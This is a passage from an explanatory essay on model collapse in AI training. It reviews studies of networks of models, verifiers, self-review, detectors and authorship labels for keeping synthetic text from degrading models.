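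Most of these studies follow one model that learns from its own output, whereas a web crawl contains text from many models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, treat the models as a network in which each link shows who learns from whom. One of their examples has six models. A and B never change after their initial training, so they act as stable sources. The other four keep learning:

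| Model | Learns from | Collapses? |
|---|---|---|
| C | A and B | No |
| D | Only its own output | Yes |
| E | B and D | Yes |
| F | C | No |

F receives no human data after its initial training, but it gets information from two stable sources through C. E also has a stable source, but it takes in the errors that build up in D. Model collapse therefore depends on whether any of a model's direct or indirect sources has stopped receiving stable data.

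The texts that F and E learn from would carry the same "AI-generated" label. To tell the safe text from the unsafe text, a developer would need to know its lineage, meaning which model wrote it and what that model had learned from. Wu and colleagues proved their result for regression and a wider class of statistical methods, and tested it on small image datasets, so it may not apply fully to language models.

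Learning from other models can also be useful. Vu and colleagues found that models pick up concepts from each other's private data, even though the developers never share that data. But the models also become more alike, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that differences between models protect against a gradual narrowing of ideas.

### Checking the data instead of its author

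A developer who doesn't know where a text came from can still check whether it is good. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, had it generate more, and kept only those that a verifier accepted. A verifier can be a person or a better model. After 40 rounds, the digits looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 originals. Without the verifier, the images degraded badly.

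The improvement came from the verifier's knowledge, which limits the method. For example, a verifier with no information about corrosion from salty air might reject every page that mentions it. Yi and colleagues prove for linear regression that the model eventually converges on the verifier's estimate rather than the true value. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the end point. If the verifier is slightly wrong, the early gains level off and can reverse.

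Having a model verify its own output is worse. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) had code models write programs, selected 5,000 per round, and trained the models further on them. They compared no review, fixed external checks such as whether the code compiled, and review by the model itself. In every case, the models ended up worse at programming than when they started.

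The external checks kept the code runnable and sometimes slowed the decline, but a program that compiles can still solve the wrong problem. In the clearest failure of self-review, the model approved its own code with increasing confidence as the code got worse.

If p is the chance that the model writes a program and r is the chance that the reviewer accepts it, that program's share of the next training set is proportional to p × r. Once the reviewer accepts every program at the same rate, r no longer affects these shares, and training continues as if there were no review.

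### What labels add

The main protection against collapse doesn't require anyone to label new text, because a developer can keep an old crawl. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories already have such data. The accumulation result doesn't need labels either, because the regression treats the original examples like all the others. By the tenth generation, those examples are only 10% of the data.

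Labels can improve on that result. With accumulation, the error in the regression example approaches 1.64 times the error from the original data alone. A developer who knew which examples were original could discard the rest and eliminate the extra error. Crawl dates would be enough to identify the original examples if all the early data were original, but they wouldn't help find new human writing.

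Dohmatob and colleagues tested what a developer could do with perfect labels. One method gave real and synthetic examples different weights. With enough real data, the best weight for the synthetic examples was close to zero. Another method, which repeatedly mixed real data with the latest model's output, restored the normal rate of improvement but still did worse than training on the real portion alone. In this theory, labels are useful mainly because they let the developer discard synthetic data.

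An imperfect filter could still help a lot, because the remaining error depends on the square of the synthetic share. The detector discussed earlier would cut the machine-written share of English-only pages from 32.8% to 12.5%. That would shrink the p²c² term by about 85%, if the text it missed was no worse than the text it caught. In a related approach, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, used a detector's estimates to decide how often to sample each text, without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it. This prevented collapse in two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and improved their performance when the data contained enough human text.

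Authorship labels aren't strictly necessary, at least in theory, and knowing only when a text arrived can help too. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that don't know the origin of any individual example. Standard training eventually estimates an average correctly, but weighting generations of data differently works better. For a broad class of classification problems, standard training can fail altogether, but other algorithms can learn the correct rule with any amount of contamination.

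Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tried to avoid the need for labels by changing the training method. They excluded from training any token the model already predicted with a probability above a threshold such as 0.9, because models assign unusually high probabilities to text they have generated themselves. In experiments where the share of original data fell from 100% to about 15%, models trained this way could take in more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. Setting the threshold too low can make the variance grow without limit in a simple simulation.

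| Study | What the training method knows about the source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dohmatob and colleagues | The true source of every example | Best to discard almost all synthetic data when there is enough real data |
| Drayson and colleagues | A detector's estimate | No collapse in two small models |
| Amin and colleagues | The generation of data, but not the author | Standard training can fail; other algorithms can succeed |
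| Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues | Nothing; ignores very predictable tokens | Tolerates over 2.3 times as much synthetic data |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Nothing; keeps all old data | Bounded error in regression |

These studies used different models and tasks, so the table doesn't rank the methods, but it does show that developers have several ways to limit collapse without a reliable label on every page. These methods become less dependable as the share of synthetic data grows. *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation* (2026) analyses learners with an imperfect watermark detector or similar metadata, and finds that its methods fall short of the theoretical optimum when synthetic data grows extremely fast compared with real data.

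Developers can do two other jobs without labelling every page. To set the balance between old and new data, they only need a good estimate of the machine-written share of each collection. To notice collapse, they need a reference set free of machine-written text, which can be fairly small and come from before 2022. Without one, a model whose output was becoming less varied could seem to improve because the test text had become just as predictable. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, recommend watching for falling variety and worse performance on rare subjects, both of which can appear early.

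For a whole crawl, though, developers often have to guess. Myakala and colleagues point out that experiments on collapse show how it unfolds but don't give a way to decide whether an unlabelled collection is safe to train on.

Even a perfect authorship label would not reliably identify synthetic data as the theory defines it. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of real data. By that definition, a machine's exact copy of a government table would be harmless, while a person's badly transcribed copy would count as synthetic. Armstrong's small experiment at Ericsson also suggests that a text's source is a poor guide to its quality.

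### Laboratories already train on synthetic data

The strongest practical objection to the fear of collapse is that developers deliberately train on machine-written text and get good results. Vu and colleagues describe how the developers of Phi used synthetic "textbook" data and later fine-tuned a model on more synthetic data to fill gaps in its mathematics. Yi and colleagues cite similar successes in image recognition, image generation and language. They also note that developers usually filter synthetic data before using it.

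This is good evidence that machine authorship doesn't make a text unsuitable for training. Excluding all machine-written text would throw away useful material. Even if a law required labels, developers couldn't tell from the labels alone which of the labelled texts to keep.

But these successes don't show that developers can do without provenance. A laboratory that makes its own training data already knows which model and prompts produced it, but a developer who collects the same text from the web a year later doesn't have that information.

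The successes also provide little evidence about what happens over many generations, or to rare knowledge. A developer can fill a gap in mathematics because tests reveal the gap and software can check many of the answers. Few tests cover corrosion in heat pumps near the sea, so a model could score higher on every published benchmark and still have lost the warning. Vu and colleagues found that developers have generally stopped describing their training data in any detail since 2023, so outsiders would struggle to investigate such a loss.
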